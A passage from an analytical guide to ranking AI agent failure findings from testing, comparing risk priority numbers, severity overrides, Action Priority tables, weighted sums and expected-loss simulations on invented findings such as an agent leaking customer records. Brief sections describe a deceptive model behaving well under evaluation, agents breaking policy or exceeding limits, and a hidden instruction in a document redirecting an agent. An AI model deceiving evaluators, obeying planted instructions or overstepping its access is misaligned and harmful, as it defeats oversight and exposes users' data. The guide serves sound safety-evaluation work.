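They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. The estimates were still rough. On the smaller model, for events that rare, 95% of repeated estimates were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true value, which is two or three steps on the half-decade scale. The models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were properties of generated text, not actions by an agent. The method also requires changing the model's weights, which a team testing somebody else's commercial agent usually can't do.

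A third approach needs only a measure of how close each run came to failing. Jones and colleagues transform each query's probability p of drawing a harmful answer into a score, −ln(−ln p), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rank, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A forecast from ten points is sensitive to which queries were in the test, and it assumes that the test queries come from the same population as real ones.

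### Near misses

A near miss is a run in which the agent goes part of the way to a failure. For D, the agent might attach customer records to a message that the user refuses to send, or that goes to a colleague instead of an outsider. Such runs can end in success, so a tester who checks only the result overlooks them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Levy and colleagues in which web agents broke a written policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed.

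Public records contain few near misses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 22 incidents in which agents went beyond their limits, and found that the reports don't give the number of earlier attempts or how many of them a check blocked. The team therefore has to count near misses in its own logs, where it knows the number of runs.

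To estimate a failure rate from near misses, a team also needs to know how often a near miss becomes an actual failure. For example, if an agent attached customer records to an internal message in 8 of 1,000 runs, the team still has to find out how often it picks an outside address in the same situation.

### Steps that must all go wrong

D happens only if the agent opens customer records, attaches them to a message and addresses the message to an outsider, and the checks then miss it. A fault tree shows such combinations, and Touzet and colleagues recommend using it to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident. The team can then test each step separately by starting the agent from a prepared situation.

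Testing each step of a task separately can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to show that an outcome is rare. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyse a published test of whether two of Google's Gemini models could complete a dangerous four-step task. The testers started each model ten times at the beginning of each step, and it failed every time. In the reanalysis, these 40 attempts per model give an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. Forty failures at the whole task would give a standard 97.5% upper bound of 8.8%, or about 1 in 11.

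The gain comes from multiplying four small probabilities, which is valid only if the steps don't share a cause. If each of D's three steps goes wrong in 1% of runs and the causes are independent, all three go wrong once in a million runs. But a hidden instruction in a document, telling the agent to email the customer list to an outside address, would cause all three errors at once. If that instruction causes every error, all three steps go wrong in 1% of runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work on component testing showing that if failures can depend on each other in any way, testing the parts has no advantage over testing the whole.

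The risk also depends on what happens when an agent retries. By one calculation, the published record can cover 169 single-step attempts while keeping the chance of completing the task below 1% if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. An agent that saves notes or files between attempts is closer to the second case. Both figures assume that the prepared situations resemble those the agent reaches by itself.

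Even without a failure rate, the list of steps shows where a fix would work. If the mail tool blocks outside messages from carrying attachments from the customer database, the agent can't leak records by this route, whether it would have done so once in 300 runs or once in a million.

### A model that deceives its evaluators

The sample entry on deceptive alignment by Touzet and colleagues is a harder case than D. It is rated catastrophic, rare and almost undetectable, which gives a risk priority number of roughly 200 on ten-point scales and would rank a model secretly working against its developers below needless comments in the invented team's list.

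Severity and detection are 10 almost by definition here, so the RPN depends entirely on the occurrence score, which clean runs can't be used to estimate. The rule of three assumes that each run is an independent chance to see the failure. But a deceptive model might behave well in every test, so a thousand clean runs would amount to one observation, which a safe model would also produce. Occurrence in this entry is the probability that the model is deceptive at all, whereas for D it is a share of runs.

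Suppose the evaluators think there is a 1% chance that a model is deceptive, and that their tests would expose a deceptive model 5% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the probability falls to

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99) = 0.95%

If the tests would expose a deceptive model 90% of the time, the same clean result lowers the probability that the model is deceptive to 0.1%. Better methods of exposing deception therefore lower this probability far more than extra runs of the same test.

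The score adds nothing to this reasoning. The cause that Touzet and colleagues enter in the worksheet is more useful, because developers can change training that rewards a model for tricking its reviewers. Asking raters for a probability and their reasons could expose a disagreement worth discussing, and doesn't require an RPN.

### Reviewing every catastrophic finding

A severity override is a rule that the team reviews any finding with catastrophic severity, whatever its overall score. Engineers in other industries already use versions of it. According to TWI's *What is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, design teams usually highlight severity ratings of 8 or 9 for action "regardless of the total RPN". Quality-One tells teams to eliminate any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10 and to improve detection only as a last resort. Car makers went further and replaced the RPN with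 a table of action priorities in their 2019 handbook, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*.

TWI also describes a "critical characteristic" label, which usually requires a severity of 9 or 10 and occurrence and detection ratings above 3. With an occurrence of 1, D would not get the label. Any rule with an occurrence condition again depends on the disputed occurrence score.

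The main argument for the override is that the decision to review D no longer depends on an unknown rate. The review also takes little time, since four engineers who discuss D for half an hour spend two hours of work. Even if D happens only once in 2.5 million runs, it wastes an average of 0.02 hours per run, so a review that leads to a working fix would save those two hours within about 100 runs, not counting the time spent on the fix. The override also has precedents in other sectors. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that every sector combines firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. They also warn that analysts who are short of time may underestimate catastrophic outcomes.

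In the invented team's list, the rule selects A and D. The team must review both but doesn't have to repair them. The engineers might instead remove the agent's access, order more tests, or accept the risk. If they accept it, a named person signs the decision and gives the reason.

### When everything becomes catastrophic

Critics of an override can reply that raters will inflate severity until the rule selects nearly everything. Some scoring instructions already encourage higher scores, such as Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, which tells raters whose value falls between two numbers to "always select the higher number". Severity is easy to inflate for agents because a system that can send messages and run commands could in principle do almost any damage. A rater could argue, for example, that a needless comment might one day contain a password.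 Engineers who want their own finding fixed have a motive to inflate its score, while those who would have to do the repair have a motive to score it an 8 and avoid the review.

If raters marked 40 of 60 findings as catastrophic, reviewing those 40 for half an hour each would take 20 hours, and the team would again need a way to decide which to review first.

Requiring raters to write out a path from the logged behaviour to the loss, with at most one further ordinary mishap, prevents most inflated severity scores. The password story fails this test if the logs never show the agent handling a password near a comment. Severity levels above 10 also help, because they rank D ahead of A when time is short. A fixed quota of catastrophic findings would be simpler, but it would leave real catastrophes unreviewed if a campaign found more than the quota allows. It is safer to track the share of top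 scores and have raters rescore the reference cases if it rises.

An inflated score wastes half an hour of the team's time, while a missed leak could waste 100,000 hours. This favours the override, though less strongly than a comparison of hours alone would, because reviewers who face forty supposed catastrophes may stop checking them carefully, as users do with permission prompts.

Raters can also set severity too low by scoring only the harm that occurred. Suppose an agent attaches the wrong spreadsheet to a message for an outsider, but the spreadsheet is empty. Nobody has to repair anything, so the finding might get a severity of 1 and never reach review. Before scoring it, raters should check which other files the agent could have attached.

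## Ranking rules that do not multiply scores

A severity override ensures that someone reviews findings A and D, but the hypothetical team still has to rank its whole list. It can do this without multiplying scores by looking up each priority in a table, sorting by severity, adding weighted ratings, or calculating expected losses from estimated ranges.

### The Action Priority table

Until 2019, North American car makers required suppliers to follow the FMEA manual of AIAG, the American industry group, and German car makers required the manual of VDA, the German association. Suppliers who sold to both had to prepare separate FMEAs, according to Barsalou (2022), *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. The two groups then published a joint handbook, and AIAG (2019) announced that the handbook's Action Priority tables would replace the RPN. SAE International's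 *J1739* (2021) introduced the same method, though Barsalou notes that the standard still lets teams choose the RPN.

To assign an Action Priority, the team looks up a failure's severity, occurrence and detection scores in a table and reads off High, Medium or Low. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. In the slides *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, Gray (2019), an AIAG director, justifies the change from the RPN by pointing out that many combinations of scores give the same RPN of 80. In the new table, a failure with severity 10, occurrence 4 and detection 2 gets a High, while one with severity 2, occurrence 4 and detection 10 gets a Low.

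Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page from a software company, lists every row, and Barsalou's version agrees with it. All five of the team's findings have detection scores of 8 or more, so only the rows for detection scores from 7 to 10 matter here:

| Severity | Occurrence 1 | Occurrence 2–3 | Occurrence 4–5 | Occurrence 6–7 | Occurrence 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **9–10** | Low: D? | High: D? | High: A, D? | High | High |
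| **7–8** | Low | Medium | High | High | High: B |
| **4–6** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High: C |
| **2–3** | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium: E |
| **1** | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A severity-10 failure with an occurrence score of 1 is rated Low, even when its detection score is 10. If an engineer takes the 1,000 clean reruns as proof that finding D is very rare, D ranks below the needless comments. If the occurrence score is 2, D is rated High. On the team's scale, the border between those scores is a failure rate of 0.003%, or one run in about 33,000, and 1,000 reruns are too few to show which side of it D is on. The jump from Low to High also breaks Cox's betweenness rule, under which a small change should never move a hazard from the lowest class to the highest.

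The Low is reasonable if an occurrence score of 1 means that the cause of the failure cannot happen. Barsalou writes that a low score may indicate this, for example because a factory fixture won't accept a part the wrong way round. An agent whose mail tool can't attach customer files would deserve a 1 for the same reason. The table fails when an engineer gives a 1 to a failure that nobody has measured. The old manual handled D better because, according to Quality Digest (2020), it required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the RPN. A team that adopts the table should keep that rule and allow an occurrence score of 1 only when a design feature prevents the failure or there have been enough clean runs.

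If the Action Priority is High, the team must improve its controls or write down why the current ones are sufficient. For a Medium, it should do one or the other, and for a Low it may act. Writing a justification doesn't lower the rating. According to the Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020), a list of corrections to the handbook, both the risk and the Action Priority stay the same if the team takes no action.

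Because the table uses only the order of the scores, renumbering the scales doesn't change the result. But the output is coarse, so A, B and C are all High and the table doesn't rank them against each other. Of the 1,000 possible combinations, 318 are High, 214 are Medium and 468 are Low. A team with sixty findings could easily have twenty rated High.

Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of scores to see whether the table reduces the work. Acting on every RPN of 100 or more required 5,141 actions, while acting only on High ratings required 3,199. Acting on both High and Medium ratings required 5,275, slightly more than under the RPN rule. The simulation made every combination of scores equally common, which is not true of real worksheets, so it is more useful for describing the table than for predicting workload.

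Many improvements also leave a failure's rating in the table unchanged. If better alerts cut A's escape rate from 50% to 5%, the expected loss falls by 90%, but A stays High. Better detection alone would lower it to Medium only if the escape rate fell below 0.003%. Teams that want a lower rating therefore have to make the failure rarer, which is often the better fix but sometimes more expensive.

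Finally, the table can disagree sharply with expected loss. Compare two invented failures:

| Hours of repair work | Failure rate | Escape rate | Scores | Action Priority | Expected loss (hours per run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.005% | 9, 4, 2 | High | 0.0000125 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 3, 7, 10 | Low | 0.005 |

The failure rated Low costs 400 times as much per run. In the table's defense, the handbook ranks actions and does not claim to measure risk, as Barsalou also stresses, and car makers deliberately put injuries ahead of nuisances. That preference is legitimate, but a software team that copies the table adopts it too, even for failures that injure nobody.

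### Sorting by severity

A team can instead sort its list by severity and use occurrence, then detection, only to break ties. On the ten-point scales, A and D share the top severity, followed by B, C and E. A ranks ahead of D unless the engineers give D an occurrence score of 5, in which case the two tie. If the team extends the severity scale so that D gets a 14, D ranks first regardless of its occurrence score.

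This rule suits failures that testers have seen only once, because it can place them without a failure rate. But no difference in frequency can outweigh one step of severity. A failure that loses 1,100 hours once in ten million runs ranks above one that loses 250 hours in 1% of runs, although the second loses over 20,000 times as many hours per run on average.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* tested a version of the rule on its simulated audit system by routing findings by severity alone. Of the 10,453 findings, the rules sent 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people. The paper presents this as a 43-fold reduction in review work.

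The file-counting fault in the simulator accounts for 220 of those 243 findings. Without them, 23 of the remaining 10,233 findings go to people, a 445-fold reduction, so the paper calls its 43-fold reduction conservative. But a larger reduction is better only if the unread findings can safely wait. The 243 critical findings also came from two monitors. A team that merged findings by failure mode would have given its reviewers two lines to read, with or without a severity rule.

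More seriously, the rule left the misapplied invoice template's findings in the automatic queue. The template produced about 46 findings in every run, each rated marginal, so no person had to look at any of them. Yet the researchers argue that a team must repair such faults before monitoring can find anything subtler. When they planted one error in each of 100 runs, the monitors fired the same way on those runs as on clean ones because the template fault masked the difference.

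The template fault is obvious from the totals, but the routing ignored frequency. If "marginal" corresponds to a severity of 4 to 6, a fault in every run would get at least a Medium in the Action Priority table. The paper's full method would also weigh probability and exposure, and the logs already contained the relevant count for this fault.

### CART's weighted sum

CART, the automated testing system from Zhang and colleagues, adds ratings instead of multiplying them. A judge model rates each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, for blast radius (how widely the harm spreads) and for reproducibility (how reliably the failure recurs). It also gives its confidence in the judgement, from 0 to 1. The system then calculates

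risk score = 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × blast radius + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × (5 × confidence)

Scores of 4.2 or more get priority P0, the most urgent. Scores from 3.2 up to 4.2 get P1, scores from 2.0 up to 3.2 get P2, and anything lower gets P3. With invented ratings, the five findings come out as follows:

| Finding | Severity | Blast radius | Reproducibility | Confidence | Score | Priority |
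|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Deletes a live database table | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.95 | P1 |
| B. Pushes an unreviewed change | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 3.80 | P1 |
| D. Sends customer records to an outsider | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.70 | P1 |
| C. Edits files outside the folder | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 3.10 | P2 |
| E. Posts needless comments | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 2.80 | P2 |

D has the highest possible severity and blast radius but comes third. It would also rank below a moderate failure that scores 3.80, with a severity and blast radius of 3, a reproducibility of 5 and full confidence. The cut-offs don't separate these two failures, because both are P1.

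A very small change in the weights would alter this order. Severity and blast radius together carry 60% of the weight. At 62%, with the rest split equally between reproducibility and confidence, D would rank above the middling failure. The default weights are the settings of one experiment, and Zhang and colleagues say that the framework does not prescribe them. They suggest that a consumer product might give more weight to severity and a large organisation's system more to blast radius.

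Krisper has a more basic objection to such sums. Addition, like multiplication, is undefined on an ordinal scale, so any weights are a convention. He describes how Austria's employment service inferred weights from past records to predict who would stay unemployed, but those weights reproduced society's bias, such as women's lower chances of finding a job. An agent team usually has no record of past losses from which to infer weights.

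Including confidence in the score causes a separate problem, because doubt lowers a failure's priority and can delay the work that would resolve the doubt. D has a confidence of 0.5 because only one person saw it happen. If the team studied the log and became certain, D's score would rise to 4.20 and its priority to P0, but a team that works down the list by score may not get to that log. The team can avoid this by recording confidence in its own column and running more tests on severe findings with low confidence.

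The score has no term for how often a failure happens in ordinary use or how often checks stop it. Reproducibility can't stand in for frequency because CART searches for failures and returns to weak spots. Zhang and colleagues warn that its results therefore don't estimate how common a failure is. The formula is useful for rare catastrophes because a failure rated 5 on both severity and blast radius can't score below 3.2, so it is always at least P1. However, a failure rated only 2 on both also reaches 3.2 if it is fully reproducible and the judge is certain.

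### Expected loss with ranges

Multiplying real quantities instead of scores removes the arithmetic problems, but a single number for each quantity does not show how uncertain the team may be. Krisper recommends estimating a plausible range for each input, combining the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, and comparing the result with the loss the organisation is willing to bear.

For each quantity, a rater gives a low value and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. A computer draws a random failure rate, escape rate and number of repair hours from these ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The hypothetical team treats each range as the middle 90% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which suits estimates that could be several times too high or too low.

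| Finding | Failure rate | Escape rate | Hours of repair work | Resulting loss (hours per run) | Chance that the loss is over 10 hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 to 0.8% | 35 to 70% | 700 to 6,000 | 0.3 to 12 | 7% |
| B | 4 to 6% | 1.7 to 15% | 100 to 400 | 0.1 to 1.8 | Under 0.1% |
| C | 37 to 43% | 35 to 70% | 2.5 to 10 | 0.5 to 2.2 | Under 0.1% |
| D | 0.0001 to 0.3% | 35 to 70% | 20,000 to 500,000 | 0.04 to 200 | 31% |
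| E | 18 to 23% | 10 to 40% | 0.25 to 1 | 0.008 to 0.05 | Under 0.1% |

The upper limit for D's failure rate comes from the 1,000 clean reruns. The lower limit, one run in a million, is a guess.

The simulation can also count how often one finding costs more than another. A costs more than C in 73% of draws and more than B in 85%, and C costs more than B in 77%. B costs more than E in practically all of them. With these bell curves, a short formula gives the same answers. The middle estimates for A and C are 2.03 and 0.99 hours per run, and the standard deviations of their logarithms are 1.09 and 0.47, so

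ln(2.03 / 0.99) / √(1.09² + 0.47²) = 0.61

A bell curve has 73% of its area below the point 0.61 standard deviations above the mean, so A probably deserves the first repair, but working on C for half a day first would not be a serious mistake. RPN ties the two, so it doesn't show which to repair first.

D's hours per run exceed A's in only 54% of draws, but the top of D's range is 200 hours and the top of A's is 12. A team that looked only at the middle estimates, 2.7 and 2.0, would miss this difference.

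Teams may also want to know the chance of a very large loss in a given period. Suppose the agent does 1,000 runs a month. At the middle estimate of D's failure rate, about 0.0055%, the chance that at least one leak gets past the checks in a month is under 3%. Averaged over the whole range of rates, the chance is about 13%, because the higher rates make a leak much more likely. Nearly every leak in the simulation causes a loss of more than 20,000 hours. If managers would accept a loss of that size in no more than one month in a hundred, D has to be fixed or its access removed before release, even though its rate is unknown.

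A loss exceedance curve plots the chance that losses will exceed each possible amount. Krisper's "risk appetite" is a second curve on the same plot, which shows how large a loss the organisation would accept at each probability. The team has a reason to act wherever the loss exceedance curve is above the risk appetite curve.

Raters often give ranges that are too narrow, which can distort the results. The team can check its raters over time, since about eighteen of every twenty 90% ranges should contain the value that later repairs or tests reveal. Drawing inputs separately can also cause errors when they share a cause. Findings A and D may both get through because the same tired users approve the same kind of prompt. The simulation should then draw one escape rate for both, or it will exaggerate the uncertainty about which is worse.

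### Whether invented ranges are better than invented scores

A critic can fairly say that the team made up the one-in-a-million limit for D, and that a percentage calculated from a made-up number is no better than an occurrence score of 1. It may even be worse, because "54%" looks like a measurement. The critic can point to what happens when the lower limit moves:

| Lower limit for D's failure rate | Chance that D costs more than A | Chance that D costs over 100 hours per run |
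|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 11% |
| 1 in 1 million | 54% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 31% | 7% |

The middle column supports the critic. The chance that D outranks A mostly reflects the engineers' guesses, so the team should not report it as a finding.

The last column supports the reply, because the chance of losing over 100 hours per run barely changes with the guess. Losses that large happen only near the top of the range, where the reruns set the limit. If a 7% chance of such a loss is already too high for the team, it can stop arguing about the lower limit. An occurrence score also includes a guess about D's rate, but the team can't tell from the score which conclusions depend on that guess.

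Ranges can also be checked against outcomes. If a rater estimates that a repair will take 700 to 6,000 hours and it takes 9,000, the rater has evidence that the estimate was too low. An event can show that a severity of 9 should have been an 8 only if the scale has quantities attached to it.

Krisper concedes that an analyst can leave out an important factor with quantitative methods too, and that the loss an organisation tolerates is also an arbitrary threshold. For D, the team may have left out work it has never tested, because the reruns covered only one task. If the rate is higher on other tasks, the upper limit and the stable column are both wrong. The simulation can't reveal this, but recording the source of each limit makes the gap easier to notice.

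Estimating ranges takes time because each finding needs three, so sixty findings need 180. It makes sense to use a quick rule to choose the ten or so findings that are candidates for the available repair time, and to estimate ranges only for those.

### Deriving the value of controls from a model

Of the three inputs to expected loss, the escape rate is often the hardest to get, because somebody has to plant failures in a realistic copy of the system. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose to calculate the effect of the checks from a model instead. Their formula, FRIESA-K, gives the risk of one failure path as

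risk = F × R × E × S × A / K

F is the frequency of the threat, R how reachable the weak point is, E how easy it is to exploit, S the severity of the final consequence, and A how far the harm spreads along the way. K stands for the effectiveness of the controls:

K = chance of catastrophe without the controls / chance of catastrophe with them

Both chances come from a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states with a rate for each move between them. The states here include safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic. Better monitoring raises the rate of moving from compromised to detected, so the system is less likely to reach the catastrophic state within the chosen time.

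For a check that simply stops some failures, K is 1 divided by the escape rate. If controls let half of all failures through, the chance of catastrophe halves and K is 2. Finding A has a K of 2 and B a K of 20, and dividing by K gives the same expected losses as before. For A, the expected loss is 0.002 × 2,000 / 2, or 2 hours per run. The team has already measured its escape rates, so the model adds nothing to the ranking of A and B, but it could help with a control that the team hasn't built yet.

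Karim and colleagues work through two cases. In the first, corrupted sensor data leads a warehouse robot towards a collision. K is 1.527, and controls reduce the chance of catastrophe from about 77% to 50.6%. In the second, a corrupted record misleads a bank's agent that processes loan documents. K is 1.339, and controls reduce the chance from about 30% to 22.3%. The risk scores are 2,563,283 for the robot and 966,412 for the bank's agent.

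These scores have no unit. Karim and colleagues state that they have not calibrated them to money or physical damage and that readers should only compare them with each other. That comparison depends mostly on assigned inputs. The robot's score is 2.65 times the bank agent's. Severity times spread is 2.97 million for the robot and 1.125 million for the bank agent, a ratio of 2.64, while their values of K differ by only 14%. The model therefore has little influence on which case ranks higher.

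K is also only as accurate as the transition rates supplied to the model. Karim and colleagues list replacing expert-assigned values with measured ones as future work. They treat the factors in the numerator as independent, which distorts the result if weak points that are easy to reach are usually also easy to exploit. They also warn that overlapping controls need a joint model, since multiplying their separate benefits counts the same protection twice.

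The time limit matters too. It is 0.75 seconds in both cases, long enough for a robot's emergency stop but far too short for a person to notice a wrong loan record. For finding A, the limit would be the time until the service needs the deleted table, perhaps several hours, and staff alerts would matter much more.

The model is more useful for comparing controls on the same path. Karim and colleagues weakened one control at a time and recalculated the scores. The robot's risk rose most when they weakened response or detection, and the bank agent's risk rose most when they weakened detection. Severity and frequency stay fixed in this comparison, so errors in them matter less. An engineer could use the method to choose between improving the alerts and improving the restore procedure for A, then plant failures to check the answer.

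### How the rules rank the five findings

| Rule | Order, most urgent first | Where D goes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk priority number | B; A and C tied; E | From last to level with A and C |
| Sum of logarithmic scores | A and C tied; B; E | From level with E to level with A and C |
| Action Priority | A, B and C all High; E Medium | High, or Low if its occurrence score is 1 |
| Severity, then occurrence | A; B; C; E | Just behind A or level with it |
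| CART's weighted sum | A; B; C; E | Between B and C |
| Expected loss with ranges | A; C; B; E | Too close to A to call, with a far worse upper end |

Every rule ranks E last among the four measured findings, but B ranks first by RPN and third by expected loss. B's checks already stop 95% of the failures, but rules that give the escape rate little or no weight still rank B near the top.

### Which rule suits which data

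| What the team has | Rule to use | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Severity in words, and no failure rates | Sort by severity | Merge findings into failure modes first, and check the most frequent ones separately |
| Severity, occurrence and detection in words or uneven bands | Action Priority | Don't give an unmeasured failure an occurrence score of 1 |
| Scores on logarithmic scales with equal steps | Add the scores | Treat small differences as ties, and extend any open-ended top band |
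| Findings from a search for failures, rated by a judge model | Sort by severity, then by blast radius | Keep confidence in a separate column, and retest severe findings that have a low one |
| Measured rates, and estimated costs | Expected loss with ranges | Move the guessed limits and see which conclusions survive |
| A proposed control that nobody can test yet | A model of the control, such as FRIESA-K | Compare controls on one path only, and replace the result once tests are possible |

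Many teams will have different kinds of data for different findings. The invented team has measured rates for A, B, C and E but not for D. It can rank those four by expected loss and list D beside them with its range. Putting all five on one scale would mean either discarding the measurements or making one up for D.
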